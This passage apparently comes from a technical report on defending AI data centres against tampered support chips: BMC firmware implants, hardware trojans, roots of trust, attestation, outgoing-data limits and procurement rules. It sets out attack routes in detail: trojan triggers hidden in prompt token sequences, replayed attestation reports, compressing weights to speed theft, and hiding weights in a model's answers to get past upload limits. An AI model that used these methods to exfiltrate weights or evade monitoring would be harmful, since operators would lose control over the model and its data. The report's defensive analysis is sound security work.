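Outsiders have trouble judging a suspicious board. When a researcher took apart a Supermicro board after the Bloomberg story, she found parts that did not match the printed markings and one part soldered to a test point. X-rays showed that the soldered part was an ordinary coil. Board makers often leave spare positions for alternative parts, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering.

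### When silicon would be worth the trouble

The table compares the routes for an attacker who wants lasting control of a support chip.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Effect of a firmware update | How an operator could find it | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in existing firmware | A network route to the chip, or control of the host | Closes the route if it fixes the flaw | Scans, logs and unusual traffic | CVE-2024-54085 and others |
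| Malicious firmware | A flaw to install it, or access to a supplier | Removes it, unless the implant blocks the update | Comparing the flash memory with a clean copy | iLOBleed |
| Added or replaced part | Time with the server, or control of board assembly | Usually none | X-rays, the board's design files and unusual traffic | NSA interception of shipments |
| Hardware trojan | Access to the chip's design or foundry | None | Dissecting the chip and comparing it with its design | None in a server support chip |

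An operator can remove malicious firmware, but iLOBleed shows that updating through the BMC's own interface may not be enough. A technician can instead rewrite the flash memory directly with an external programmer, which bypasses the infected BMC but takes a long time across thousands of servers.

Tampered firmware also leaves a copy that investigators can study, as Amnpardaz did with iLOBleed. So far, though, no one has publicly identified the attackers who used iLOBleed or exploited CVE-2024-54085. A hardware trojan is harder to find, but its discovery would point to the small number of people who could have changed the design or the masks. An attacker who cares most about avoiding blame may prefer to exploit an ordinary programming mistake, which thousands of people could have found.

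The designer of a hardware trojan also has to choose its trigger and payload before the chip is made, and cannot later correct an error or adapt the trojan to new firmware. Many triggers require the attacker to send something to the chip. An attacker who can reach a BMC over the management network to do that can often exploit a firmware flaw instead, so the trojan adds little until the operator has fixed those flaws.

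How much easier these routes are than altering silicon depends on the chip. An attacker who only wants to damage processors may be able to misuse a genuine voltage regulator instead of altering one. Altering silicon makes the most sense for a retimer, because altered firmware alone probably wouldn't be enough to read its traffic. Even then, an attacker who wants model weights would usually find it easier to go through the host. A retimer trojan would make sense mainly against an operator who had secured the BMCs and hosts but left PCIe traffic unencrypted.

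Tampering with silicon therefore suits a patient attacker who already has someone inside a chip designer or foundry, and whose target isolates and patches its BMCs and checks their firmware against a clean copy. The leading AI developers are more likely than most companies to become that kind of target.

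## Roots of trust, attestation and second suppliers

Most attackers would target a support chip's firmware, so an operator's first defence is to check that firmware whenever a server starts. A root of trust does this before the firmware runs, and many roots of trust can also sign an attestation for another computer to check. Neither method examines a chip's circuits.

### Checking firmware before it runs

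A platform root of trust is usually a separate chip near the flash memory that holds the BMC's firmware and the host's start-up firmware. NIST published guidelines for the job in 2018, and ASPEED's *Root of Trust Security IC (PFR IC)* sums them up as protection, detection and recovery. A typical check goes like this:

1. The server receives standby power. The root of trust starts first and holds the BMC and the host processor in reset, so neither can run any code.
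2. Read-only code inside the root of trust checks the chip's own firmware.
3. The root of trust reads the BMC's firmware from flash and computes its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the firmware.
4. It uses a stored public key to check the maker's signature. It also checks that the version is no older than a minimum recorded in fuses, which a chip can set only once. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw.
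5. If the firmware passes, the root of trust lets the BMC start. It checks the host's start-up firmware in the same way.
6. If a check fails, the root of trust can restore a good copy from a second flash chip.

Products differ in how much of this they do. The TS50x chips that Microchip (2026) announced in April only verify signatures and keep the main processor in reset until the check succeeds. ASPEED's AST1060 does more, including filtering traffic to the flash and on I2C buses while the server runs.

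The *Introduction* to the documentation of OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for root-of-trust chips, describes two ways to wire them. One places the root of trust between the BMC and its flash, where it passes reads through and intercepts writes. The other, which the project prefers, uses two flash chips and a switch. The BMC reads directly from whichever flash chip the root of trust selects, and updates go to the other one.

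CHIPS Alliance (2025) acknowledges that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate root of trust by adding a device to the flash wires. The root of trust would then read genuine firmware while the BMC received altered code. Trammell Hudson's implant altered data at the same point on the board.

The BMC can narrow this gap by checking the code itself. According to *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, the AST2600 copies its first code into memory inside the chip and verifies it there against stored keys. The server maker has to enable this. NVIDIA's H100 GPU also checks its first firmware twice, first with a separate root of trust and then with read-only code in the GPU, according to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

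### Sending the result to a verifier

An operator with thousands of servers also needs to know the results. The usual protocol for collecting them is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for requesting a device's identity and firmware record. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how it works in a GB200 switch tray, where five roots of trust protect the firmware of the BMC, a programmable chip, the tray's processor and the two NVLink switch chips.

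1. The verifier, a computer that the operator trusts, obtains the root of trust's certificates. These link its public key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Only the root of trust holds the matching private key.
2. The verifier chooses a random number and requests the measurements, which are mostly hashes of firmware and settings.
3. The root of trust signs the measurements together with the random number.
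4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware release.

Leaving out some formatting details, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_K(N \,\|\, m_1 \,\|\, m_2 \,\|\, \dots)$$

where $K$ is the private key, $N$ is the random number, the $m_i$ are the measurements and $\|$ means joining data end to end. The verifier accepts the report only if $\sigma$ is valid for the $N$ it chose and every $m_i$ that has a reference value matches it.

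The BMC collects these reports, including the one about its own firmware. It can withhold a report but can't forge one, because it doesn't have the key. The random number prevents it from sending an old report. But if someone requests measurements through the tray's command line without supplying a number, the BMC generates one, and a compromised BMC might then be able to pass off a report from before the attack as current. Operators can prevent this by always having the verifier choose the number.

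NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists 64 entries per report, some of them unused. The entries in use cover the firmware of the root of trust and of the chip it guards, the fuse settings, the signing keys and the number of times someone has installed a debug token.

A genuine server can also fail the comparison after an update, while the root of trust copies the new firmware into the second storage slot. The copy may take a few minutes, and until it finishes, the two slots differ and the report doesn't match the reference values. An operator checking a whole fleet therefore needs to retry before raising an alarm.

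### What a signed report would reveal

The table applies this design to the kinds of tampering in earlier sections. Its answers are based on what the attestation report measures and assume that the verifier chose the random number.

| Change | Would the report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altered BMC firmware in flash | Yes, because the hash differs |
| Old BMC firmware with a genuine signature | Yes, because the version and hash differ |
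| Whole tray or management module replaced with another genuine one | Only if the operator recorded the original's identity |
| BMC chip replaced, with the flash and the root of trust left in place | Probably not |
| Altered settings stored outside the firmware image | Only if the root of trust measures them |
| Attacker takes over a running BMC through a flaw | No, because the firmware in flash stays the same |
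| Trojan in the BMC's silicon | No |
| Trojan in the root of trust | No, if it also falsifies the measurements |

NVIDIA leaves serial numbers out of its reference values because they differ between devices. An operator who only compares reports with those values would therefore accept any genuine NVIDIA root of trust, including one in a substituted tray. Recording each device's certificate at delivery would solve this, unless someone had already swapped the tray.

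Replacing only the BMC chip is harder to notice because the BMC signs nothing in this design. A tampered BMC running the genuine firmware would produce the same hash as a genuine one. A BMC with its own built-in identity would reveal a substitution, but not a trojan added before the maker gave the chip that identity. An identity check would also miss any chip that reports its firmware correctly and misbehaves later.

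A trojan in the root of trust would be especially damaging, but it would have to do more than skip a signature check, because the verifier would notice if the chip reported the altered firmware's true hash. The trojan would also have to report the expected hash, which changes with every release, so it would need extra circuitry or help from the altered firmware. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* assumes that the root of trust's read-only code has no vulnerabilities and that nobody can extract its secrets, and software can't test either assumption.

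Many support chips can't produce these reports. NVIDIA offers SPDM attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network chips, on BlueField-3 and on the NVLink 6 switch chip, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Voltage regulator controllers don't seem to use anything comparable, and their PMBus link doesn't authenticate commands, so they depend on the BMC and the board design for protection.

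### Caliptra and the limits of open code

Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design in ASPEED's AST1840, is a block that chipmakers build into their own chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and anyone may use its circuit code and firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and starts up in under a fifth of a second. It records the firmware and settings that the chip starts with and signs reports with a key unique to that chip. Because Caliptra is inside the processor, an attacker can't bypass it just by adding a device to the board's wiring.

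In passive mode, other parts of the chip load the firmware and send Caliptra the measurements, so this mode depends on those parts sending accurate measurements. In subsystem mode, Caliptra controls start-up for the whole chip and also handles updates and recovery. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a draft of version 2.1, includes a table of threats and countermeasures, which leaves the countermeasure blank for a chip that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements.

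Open code lets outsiders look for mistakes and backdoors in the design. Microsoft, for example, paid for an outside review of version 0.9 (NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023)). But a code review would not reveal a change made to the circuit during layout, mask-making or fabrication. The specification leaves foundry integration, physical layout protections, certification and post-manufacture testing to others.

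An inspector also cannot compare a chip directly with the published code, because two companies that use the same code will produce different layouts, so the inspector still needs the chipmaker's layout files. Caliptra is small, so a focused inspection of it takes less work than examining a whole BMC, but an attacker could place a trojan just outside the block, in the circuits that supply its measurements.

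The factory also has to give each chip a secret from which it derives its signing key. Someone who stole those secrets could make other devices pass as genuine. Caliptra stores the secret in scrambled form to make this harder, but its specification leaves the factory's security out of scope.

### OpenPRoT

OpenPRoT provides open firmware for the separate root-of-trust chip. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that also hosts Caliptra, announced it in October 2025. Existing firmware is often specific to one platform, which makes it expensive to change suppliers. OpenPRoT is meant to give chips from different makers the same features and interfaces. ABI Research describes it as led by AMD and designed to run on top of Caliptra.

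A chip running OpenPRoT can answer a verifier's requests and can also verify other devices on the board, such as network cards and storage controllers, without an outside connection. That would help an operator whose servers can't reach an external verifier, but the local result is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it.

The OpenPRoT specification is at version 0.5, and the sections on how the root of trust and connected devices recover from attacks are still marked "TBD". *Hardware Targets*, an unofficial guide, lists ASPEED's AST1060 as the project's main target. In August, ASPEED (2026) announced a demonstration of OpenPRoT attestation on that chip. The project is meant to reduce dependence on single suppliers, but it is starting on hardware from the dominant BMC maker.

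### When one company makes both chips

ASPEED supplies most BMCs and also sells the AST1060 and the newer AST1080, which can protect them. An operator who uses an ASPEED BMC with either chip depends on one company for both the BMC and the chip that checks its firmware.

Using another maker's root of trust with ASPEED's BMC would help mainly against an insider at ASPEED who could weaken both the root of trust and the BMC's own start-up check. The attacker would then need access to two companies. It wouldn't find a trojan in the BMC itself, because a root of trust examines only firmware. ASPEED's own root of trust would still stop an outsider's altered firmware, since the server maker, not ASPEED, normally signs BMC firmware.

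An accidental flaw could also affect both chips. Pantsdown, the flaw in ASPEED's older BMCs, appeared in two successive chips, so design features do carry over. ASPEED (2026) said in June that its AST2700 BMC, its AST1080 and two of its satellite controllers all use Caliptra. It called the result "unbreachable", which goes well beyond anything in Caliptra's specification. A serious mistake in Caliptra could weaken both the BMC and the chip that guards it.

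| Root of trust | Connection to an ASPEED BMC | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEED AST1060 or AST1080 | Same designer | One insider might weaken both chips |
| Microchip CEC173x or TS1800 | Different designer | The TS1800 was only available to early adopters in April 2026 |
| Lattice control FPGA | Different designer, but ASPEED's partner on the AST1840 | The FPGA's configuration file also needs protection |
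| Operator's own chip | Different designer | Only very large companies can justify the cost |
| Axiado AX3080 | Replaces the BMC as well | One chip contains both the BMC and its root of trust |

SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an older article, reported that Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell already used a separate root-of-trust chip in their servers. An operator that designs its own chip gains the most independence at the design stage, but may still have it made at the same foundry ASPEED uses.

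Buying chips from two makers doesn't guarantee different firmware. AMI, which makes the MegaRAC BMC firmware, also sells Tektagon, firmware for roots of trust. AMI's *Rock-Solid Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes versions of Tektagon for both Microchip's and ASPEED's chips. A server could therefore have an ASPEED BMC and a Microchip root of trust that both run AMI's code.

The ASPEED BMCs in NVIDIA's racks probably have a root of trust from another company. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations*, part of the BlueField manual, calls the root of trust the CEC, which is the name of a Microchip product line. This supports the conclusion only if the compute trays use the same supplier as BlueField. The racks still depend on NVIDIA to issue the certificates and publish the reference values. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) says the switch tray's roots of trust don't support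 certificates from anyone else.

During a severe shortage of Microchip's CEC1712, the chip used as an external root of trust, NVIDIA offered versions of six data-centre GPUs without it, including the 80-gigabyte PCIe A100. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* shows that only the part number distinguished the two versions of each GPU in the company's catalogue. The GPUs without the chip kept their internal root of trust, but a buyer who didn't check the part number could have received less protection than expected.

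### Adoption in AI data centres

NVIDIA was shipping attestation with its AI racks by 2025. According to the GB300 release notes, the HMC's firmware package includes root-of-trust firmware and a file of reference values. The BMC on each BlueField card also has a root of trust.

Caliptra is newer. CHIPS Alliance's July 2025 specification described it as a firm commitment for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products. In its outlook for 2026, ABI Research noted that vendors had not yet announced individual product lines. ASPEED had done so for management chips by June 2026, but the AST2600, which predates Caliptra, is probably still the most common BMC in AI racks.

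This evidence covers only what suppliers sell. An operator can buy a rack with these features and never request its attestation reports, and no one seems to publish how many AI data centres check them.

### Two BMC suppliers and a plug-in module

Approving a second BMC supplier would protect an operator from shortages and stop a single trojan from reaching every server. It could also make theft more likely by raising the chance that some servers contain a trojan. Suppose each supplier's chips independently have a probability $p$ of containing a trojan. With one supplier, the chance that the whole fleet has one is $p$. With two, the chance of a trojan somewhere in the fleet is $1-(1-p)^2$ and the chance of one in every server is $p^2$. If $p$ is 1%, those chances are 1.99% and 0.01%.

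Using two suppliers helps most against an attacker who wants to shut down the entire fleet. It may make stealing a model easier, though, because a single compromised host can be enough. ASPEED and Nuvoton aren't fully independent. Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists both as participants in the project, and they may share a foundry.

The main cost is engineering, since the operator would have two sets of firmware to maintain and perhaps two board layouts.

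The Open Compute Project's Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) addresses the layout problem by moving the BMC onto a standard plug-in card. A Microchip brochure shows an example module with the BMC, its flash, a programmable logic chip and a root of trust. An operator that wanted to change BMC suppliers could redesign the card and keep the main board, but would still have to adapt the firmware, which must be configured for each board's sensors and power circuits. OpenPRoT's goals include a standard connector for a root-of-trust card on the module, which would let operators replace the BMC and the root of trust separately.

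An intruder with a few minutes at the server could also replace a plug-in module, swapping the BMC and its root of trust together. Operators who use these modules therefore have more reason to record each one's identity.

### Networks, inventories and inspection

An isolated management network is probably the best value of these remedies because it helps against both firmware attacks and hardware trojans. Attackers have a harder time reaching a BMC, sending a trigger to a trojan or getting data out. The isolated network doesn't stop a compromised host from reaching its own BMC, and it protects less if the BMC shares the host's network card.

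Operators can also limit BMC traffic, since a BMC needs to contact only a few known computers and usually sends little data. At a limit of 1 megabit a second, one BMC would take about 93 days to send out a terabyte. An attacker with a thousand BMCs could send it in a little over two hours, so the operator also needs to limit the total traffic leaving the network. Firmware updates and remote consoles would need exceptions, which take staff time to manage.

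A component inventory, or bill of materials, records which chips and firmware versions each server contains. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document, describes software that builds these inventories and compares firmware with more than 15 million known images. An inventory won't reveal a hidden circuit, but once someone finds one, the operator can use the inventory to identify which servers to isolate. For this, it needs to list the parts in each individual server, because two servers of the same model can contain regulators from different makers.

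Dissecting sample chips is the only one of these remedies that could find a hidden circuit directly, but it requires the design files. A cloud company that buys huge numbers of chips could make access to those files a condition of purchase, but a smaller buyer has little influence over a supplier that already has more orders than it can fill.

### US procurement rules

Section 1513 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The department must then change its contracting rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host those systems follow the framework.

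The framework has to cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as deliberate tampering. It must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

It is unclear whether this covers support chips. The law defines the technology as an AI system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, but its examples are code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software. Eclypsium says the law also covers the underlying hardware and firmware. That reading is possible, and the mention of counterfeit parts supports it. However, the definition never mentions chips, and Eclypsium sells products for complying with the law.

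The requirements would apply only to companies with a Defense Department agreement for such work, and the department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The law sets no deadline for finishing the framework, but it required a progress update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. As of early December 2026, neither a finished framework nor a contract rule based on it seems to be public.

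Other sections of the same act restrict buying from or dealing with organisations in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Rules based on a supplier's country would do little to reduce dependence on ASPEED or Nuvoton, since both are Taiwanese.

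## From one bad chip to a whole fleet, compared with accelerators

A tampered support chip can harm a whole fleet only if most of the servers contain it and something triggers the copies. An attacker may need only one server to steal a model, but also needs a way to send the weights out of the data centre. Corrupting a model's calculations or shutting down a cluster doesn't require sending data out.

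### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

An operator running 100,000 GB300 accelerators in racks of 72 would need 1,389 racks. At the 71 BMCs per rack that udn reported, the cluster would have about 98,600 BMCs. About 25,000 of them would manage the compute trays, whose hosts load the model weights.

A board design normally uses one BMC model throughout, because another maker's chip wouldn't fit. If the operator bought a single tray design, ASPEED made either all 25,000 compute-tray BMCs or none of them. An operator with several designs would have a mixture, and would have to work out ASPEED's share from its own inventory rather than from the company's 70% to 80% share of the BMC market.

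The cluster would take only a small part of ASPEED's output. Its BMCs would equal about 0.15% of the 65.77 million units that ASPEED expects the BMC market to reach in 2030, according to udn. Assuming each wafer yields 1,000 working chips, 99 wafers would supply every BMC in the cluster. But a foundry employee is unlikely to know which wafers will end up there, so the attacker would probably have to alter far more, and most of the tampered chips would go to other buyers.

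### What sets the copies off

A trojan in so many chips must stay inactive in nearly all of them to avoid discovery. If ASPEED supplied 80% of the 2030 market and every chip had the trojan, about 53 million new copies would enter service that year. Even a one-in-a-million chance per copy per year of triggering by accident would cause about 53 unexplained failures a year, and someone might investigate one of them.

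A date is the simplest trigger for a BMC, which normally keeps track of the time. Every copy could act at once without receiving a message, even on an isolated network. But the attacker would have to choose the date before manufacture and could not call off the attack. A date works less well as a trigger for a retimer or voltage regulator, since neither needs the date to do its job.

A network message lets the attacker choose when to act, but it has to reach every chip. The operator's own control systems can already reach them all. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from NIST, call this part of a data centre the management zone, which administrators use to configure servers, storage and networks. The draft leaves the supply chain to separate work.

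CISA (2023) and the NSA published joint guidance on protecting BMCs. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* explains that attackers can spread implants by abusing the software administrators use to manage large numbers of servers remotely. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give lasting access to an entire fleet. Fleet-wide access is less likely if the network stops BMCs from contacting each other.

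An attacker could trigger a trojan in an accelerator with text, which normally wouldn't work on a BMC. A prompt reaches the accelerator as a series of numbers, each standing for a piece of text, and the trojan could respond to one rare series. The attacker might set it off by typing a prompt into a public chatbot, or by publishing text that the company later collects for training. The same numbers cross the PCIe link from the host, so a tampered retimer or switch could also use them as a trigger if the link is unencrypted. No one seems to have demonstrated this on any of these chips.

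### Stealing the weights

The time needed to send out a model of $S$ bytes over a link that carries $R$ bits a second is

$$t = \frac{8S}{R}$$

Sending a 2-terabyte model over a 1-gigabit-per-second management port would take about 4.4 hours. Over a 1-megabit-per-second sideband bus it would take about 185 days, and the BMC would still have to pass the data on. Both figures assume that the attacker can use the link's full bandwidth.

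An attacker who controls many BMCs can have each one send part of the model. If each of the 25,000 compute-tray BMCs sent 80 megabytes at 1 megabit a second, the whole model would leave in less than 11 minutes.

Compression makes theft faster still. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a small set of stored patterns. The result is too damaged to use, but a thief can repair it with a little more training. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to about 1.15 bits per weight, and after repair it had lost 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

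Brown and colleagues put the possible compression at 16 to 100 times. The upper figure is much less certain for a large model because it rests on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, not on tests of what a large model could still do. A BMC couldn't do the compression at a useful speed, so the attacker would need to run code on the host or the accelerators.

A faster theft gives the operator less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance $p$ of detection each day, so a theft lasting $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. If $p$ is 1%, a 185-day theft succeeds about 16% of the time. Compressing the model by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to about 12 days and raises the chance of success to 89%.

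### RAND's attackers and limits on outgoing data

The most widely used framework for this problem comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques behind the models. The table lists RAND's attacker classes, and its last column is inferred from the attacks in earlier sections.

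| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Likely route to a support chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person, several days | Up to \$1,000 | Default passwords on exposed BMCs |
| 2. Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks | Up to \$10,000 | Published flaws in unpatched BMCs |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | Up to \$1 million | New firmware flaws, or an employee's access to the management network |
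| 4. Leading state-backed group | 100 people, one year | Up to \$10 million | Intercepted shipments or a supplier's firmware updates |
| 5. Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to \$1 billion | Altered chip designs or masks |

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder than software ones for the two weakest classes of attacker. An engineer at a chip designer doesn't fit the table neatly, because they might need little money to add a trojan but would still need someone else to use it.

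Limits on outgoing data help against all five classes because they don't depend on how the attacker got in. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a low enough limit could protect the weights even if an attacker fully controlled the servers running the model. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

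RAND's limits are much stricter. At level 4, hardware such as low-capacity cables would limit all continuous outgoing traffic to a small fraction of the weights' size, for example 5% a year. At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave the isolated network in any form, including discs and paper.

| Outgoing limit | Full 2-terabyte model | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
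| 1-gigabit management port | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1-megabit sideband bus | 185 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (level 4) | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 50 gigabytes a month (level 5) | 40 months | 11 weeks | 12 days |

Level 5 keeps the level 4 limit on network traffic, though it looks looser in the table, and requires several people to approve anything that leaves. RAND also advises operators to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look, because low-precision copies work well and part of a model may be enough. That would cut the level 4 allowance to 10 gigabytes a year, and at that rate even the most compressed copy would take two years to leave.

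An allowance of 100 gigabytes a year is about 25 kilobits a second for the whole cluster, or roughly 1 bit a second for each compute-tray BMC. Routine temperature reports would exceed that, so the operator would have to keep the BMCs' control systems inside the protected area. A tampered BMC that reached those systems would still be subject to the limit.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, applies a similar physical limit to the areas that hold model weights. Larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which could rule out training one model across several data centres.

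Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to public services. If each accelerator in the example wrote 500 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the cluster would use up the 100-gigabyte yearly allowance in a little over eight minutes. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether limits could work without harming legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave. Text compresses much better than weights, so this would allow a tighter limit. An operator can more easily impose a strict limit on a cluster used only for training.

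Secrets about how a company trains its models are much smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some fit into a few sentences, while a custom training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, which would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in 16 seconds and fit easily within any of the limits above. An attacker who controls a BMC that can reach the host might find such code there, although employees' computers and conversations offer easier ways to get these secrets.

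RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through signals such as power use, but an attacker could leak an encryption key that way because it is much smaller. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a less protected backup.

### Corrupting the computation

A wrong result from one accelerator matters less in a large training run than it might seem. Suppose that each of the $N$ racks processes its own share of the data and calculates a proposed change $g_i$ to the weights. The training software applies the average:

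$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

An error $e$ in one rack's proposal shifts the average across $N$ racks by only $e/N$. With 1,389 racks, a single rack's error would have to be 1,389 times as large to have the same effect as an error of $e$ in every rack. Training software often limits extreme values, and a sudden jump in the model's error rate would alert the operator, so quiet sabotage would be easier with a trojan in most of the accelerators than in one.

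A trojan in every accelerator could also defeat the check of repeating a calculation on a second accelerator and comparing the answers. If the input triggers the trojan, both accelerators would give the same wrong answer. Another maker's accelerator would not have the trojan, but tiny rounding differences between the two makers' chips would make the answers harder to compare.

A tampered BMC can't change calculations inside an accelerator, but it may be able to take over a host that saves the model's weights to storage. CISA and the NSA warn, in guidance quoted in Eclypsium's *Securing Your Data Center Servers at the Component Level*, that an attacker could use a BMC to change data on attached storage. One server would then be enough to damage a saved copy of the whole model. The operator could detect the change by recording a hash of each copy as it leaves the accelerators and checking the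 copy against that hash before use.

A tampered retimer could alter the weights passing over one link, and a tampered voltage regulator could cause random faults, but an attacker couldn't easily use either one to control a model's answers. RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft, so they aren't a good guide to tampering. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the security industry has no shared terms for the sabotage of training runs.

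### Shutting the cluster down

A BMC's normal functions include switching off its server, so a trojan would have to do less to cause a shutdown than to carry out the other two attacks. At up to 142 kilowatts a rack, turning off all 1,389 racks would cut power demand by as much as 197 megawatts at once, which would also be a problem for the power supplier.

An attacker may be able to disrupt a training run without tampering with most of the servers. When one of the run's racks fails, the run stops until the operator brings in a spare. If 2% of the cluster's racks are spares, 28 rack failures would use them up. The operator could still restart the run on fewer racks, so a small attack would cause delay, while a tampered chip in every tray could stop all work.

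Recovery depends on what the attacker changed. If the BMCs only turned the servers off, cutting and restoring the mains power might be enough. If the attacker also altered the BMCs' firmware, technicians might have to rewrite the flash memory in each tray by hand. At 15 minutes a tray, 50 people working eight hours a day would need about 16 days. A trojan in the silicon could act again after the restart, and replacement chips are scarce.

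Tampered regulators could do more lasting harm by damaging the processors, but only on boards that contain the altered part. For the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that different parts of an organisation buy through separate channels, so that an attacker who corrupts one supply chain doesn't reach the whole organisation.

### How the chips compare with an accelerator

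The table applies to a GB300 cluster. E marks a published experiment or a real attack, D marks suppliers' documents, technical standards or press reports, and I marks an inference. No one seems to have published an experiment with a trojan in a data-centre accelerator.

| | BMC | PCIe retimer | PCIe switch | Regulator controller | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unencrypted weights | Through the host: E for HPE's iLO4, I for ASPEED | Traffic on one link: I | Traffic of several devices: I | None: I | All the weights it holds: D |
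| Way out | Its own network port: D | None of its own: I | The network chip that contains it: I | None of its own: I | Network chips, the host or the model's answers: I |
| Trigger | Network message: E, using firmware flaws. Date: I | Pattern in the data: I | Pattern in the data or a command: I | PMBus command: E | Pattern in prompts or training data: I |
| Share of the cluster | Probably every tray: I | Few or none: I | Every tray, inside the network chip: D | Unknown | Every tray: D |
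| Inspection effort | High at 28 nm: E, on test chips | Very high at 5 nm: I | Very high at 3 to 5 nm: I | Lower at 40 to 65 nm: E, on test chips | Highest: I |
| Replacing it | New board or plug-in module: I | Another maker's part, perhaps with board changes: I | New network chip: I | New settings, perhaps a new board: I | New accelerator: I |

A tampered accelerator would be the most powerful of these chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data is unencrypted in an accelerator's cores and memory during computation, so encrypting the PCIe link or the host's memory would not protect it there. One GB300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory and could hold about a seventh of the 2-terabyte model. Accelerators exchange data constantly, so several tampered ones might be able to collect the rest of the model.

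One reason to worry more about support chips than accelerators is that a tampered support chip may have an easier route for sending stolen data out of the data centre. An accelerator has no port on the management network or the internet. It can exchange data with other accelerators through the network chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that operators have no points on these internal networks where they can inspect the traffic. But the stolen data would still have to cross the data centre's outer boundary, where the operator can limit and inspect it. A BMC on a badly isolated network might not face that barrier.

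A tampered accelerator could instead hide the weights in the model's answers, but text would be slow. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. If 1% of that could carry hidden data, an attacker with 10,000 accounts would collect 3 megabytes a day, and even a copy of the weights compressed 100 times would take about 18 years. Images and video would be faster because they contain far more data.

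Accelerators probably also receive more scrutiny than support chips. Their designers test them heavily, and customers run them at full load for months, so a trojan that often caused errors would stand out. But ordinary testing rarely finds a well-hidden trigger. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that secret designs make AI hardware hard for independent researchers to study. A large accelerator also has far more circuitry to inspect than a BMC, and more engineers work on it who could alter the design.

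Support chips can also weaken an accelerator's protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on security features in the host's processor, and the makers of commercial accelerators don't claim to protect against physical attacks. An operator who relies on that isolation therefore still has to check the host's attestation before releasing the key to the weights.
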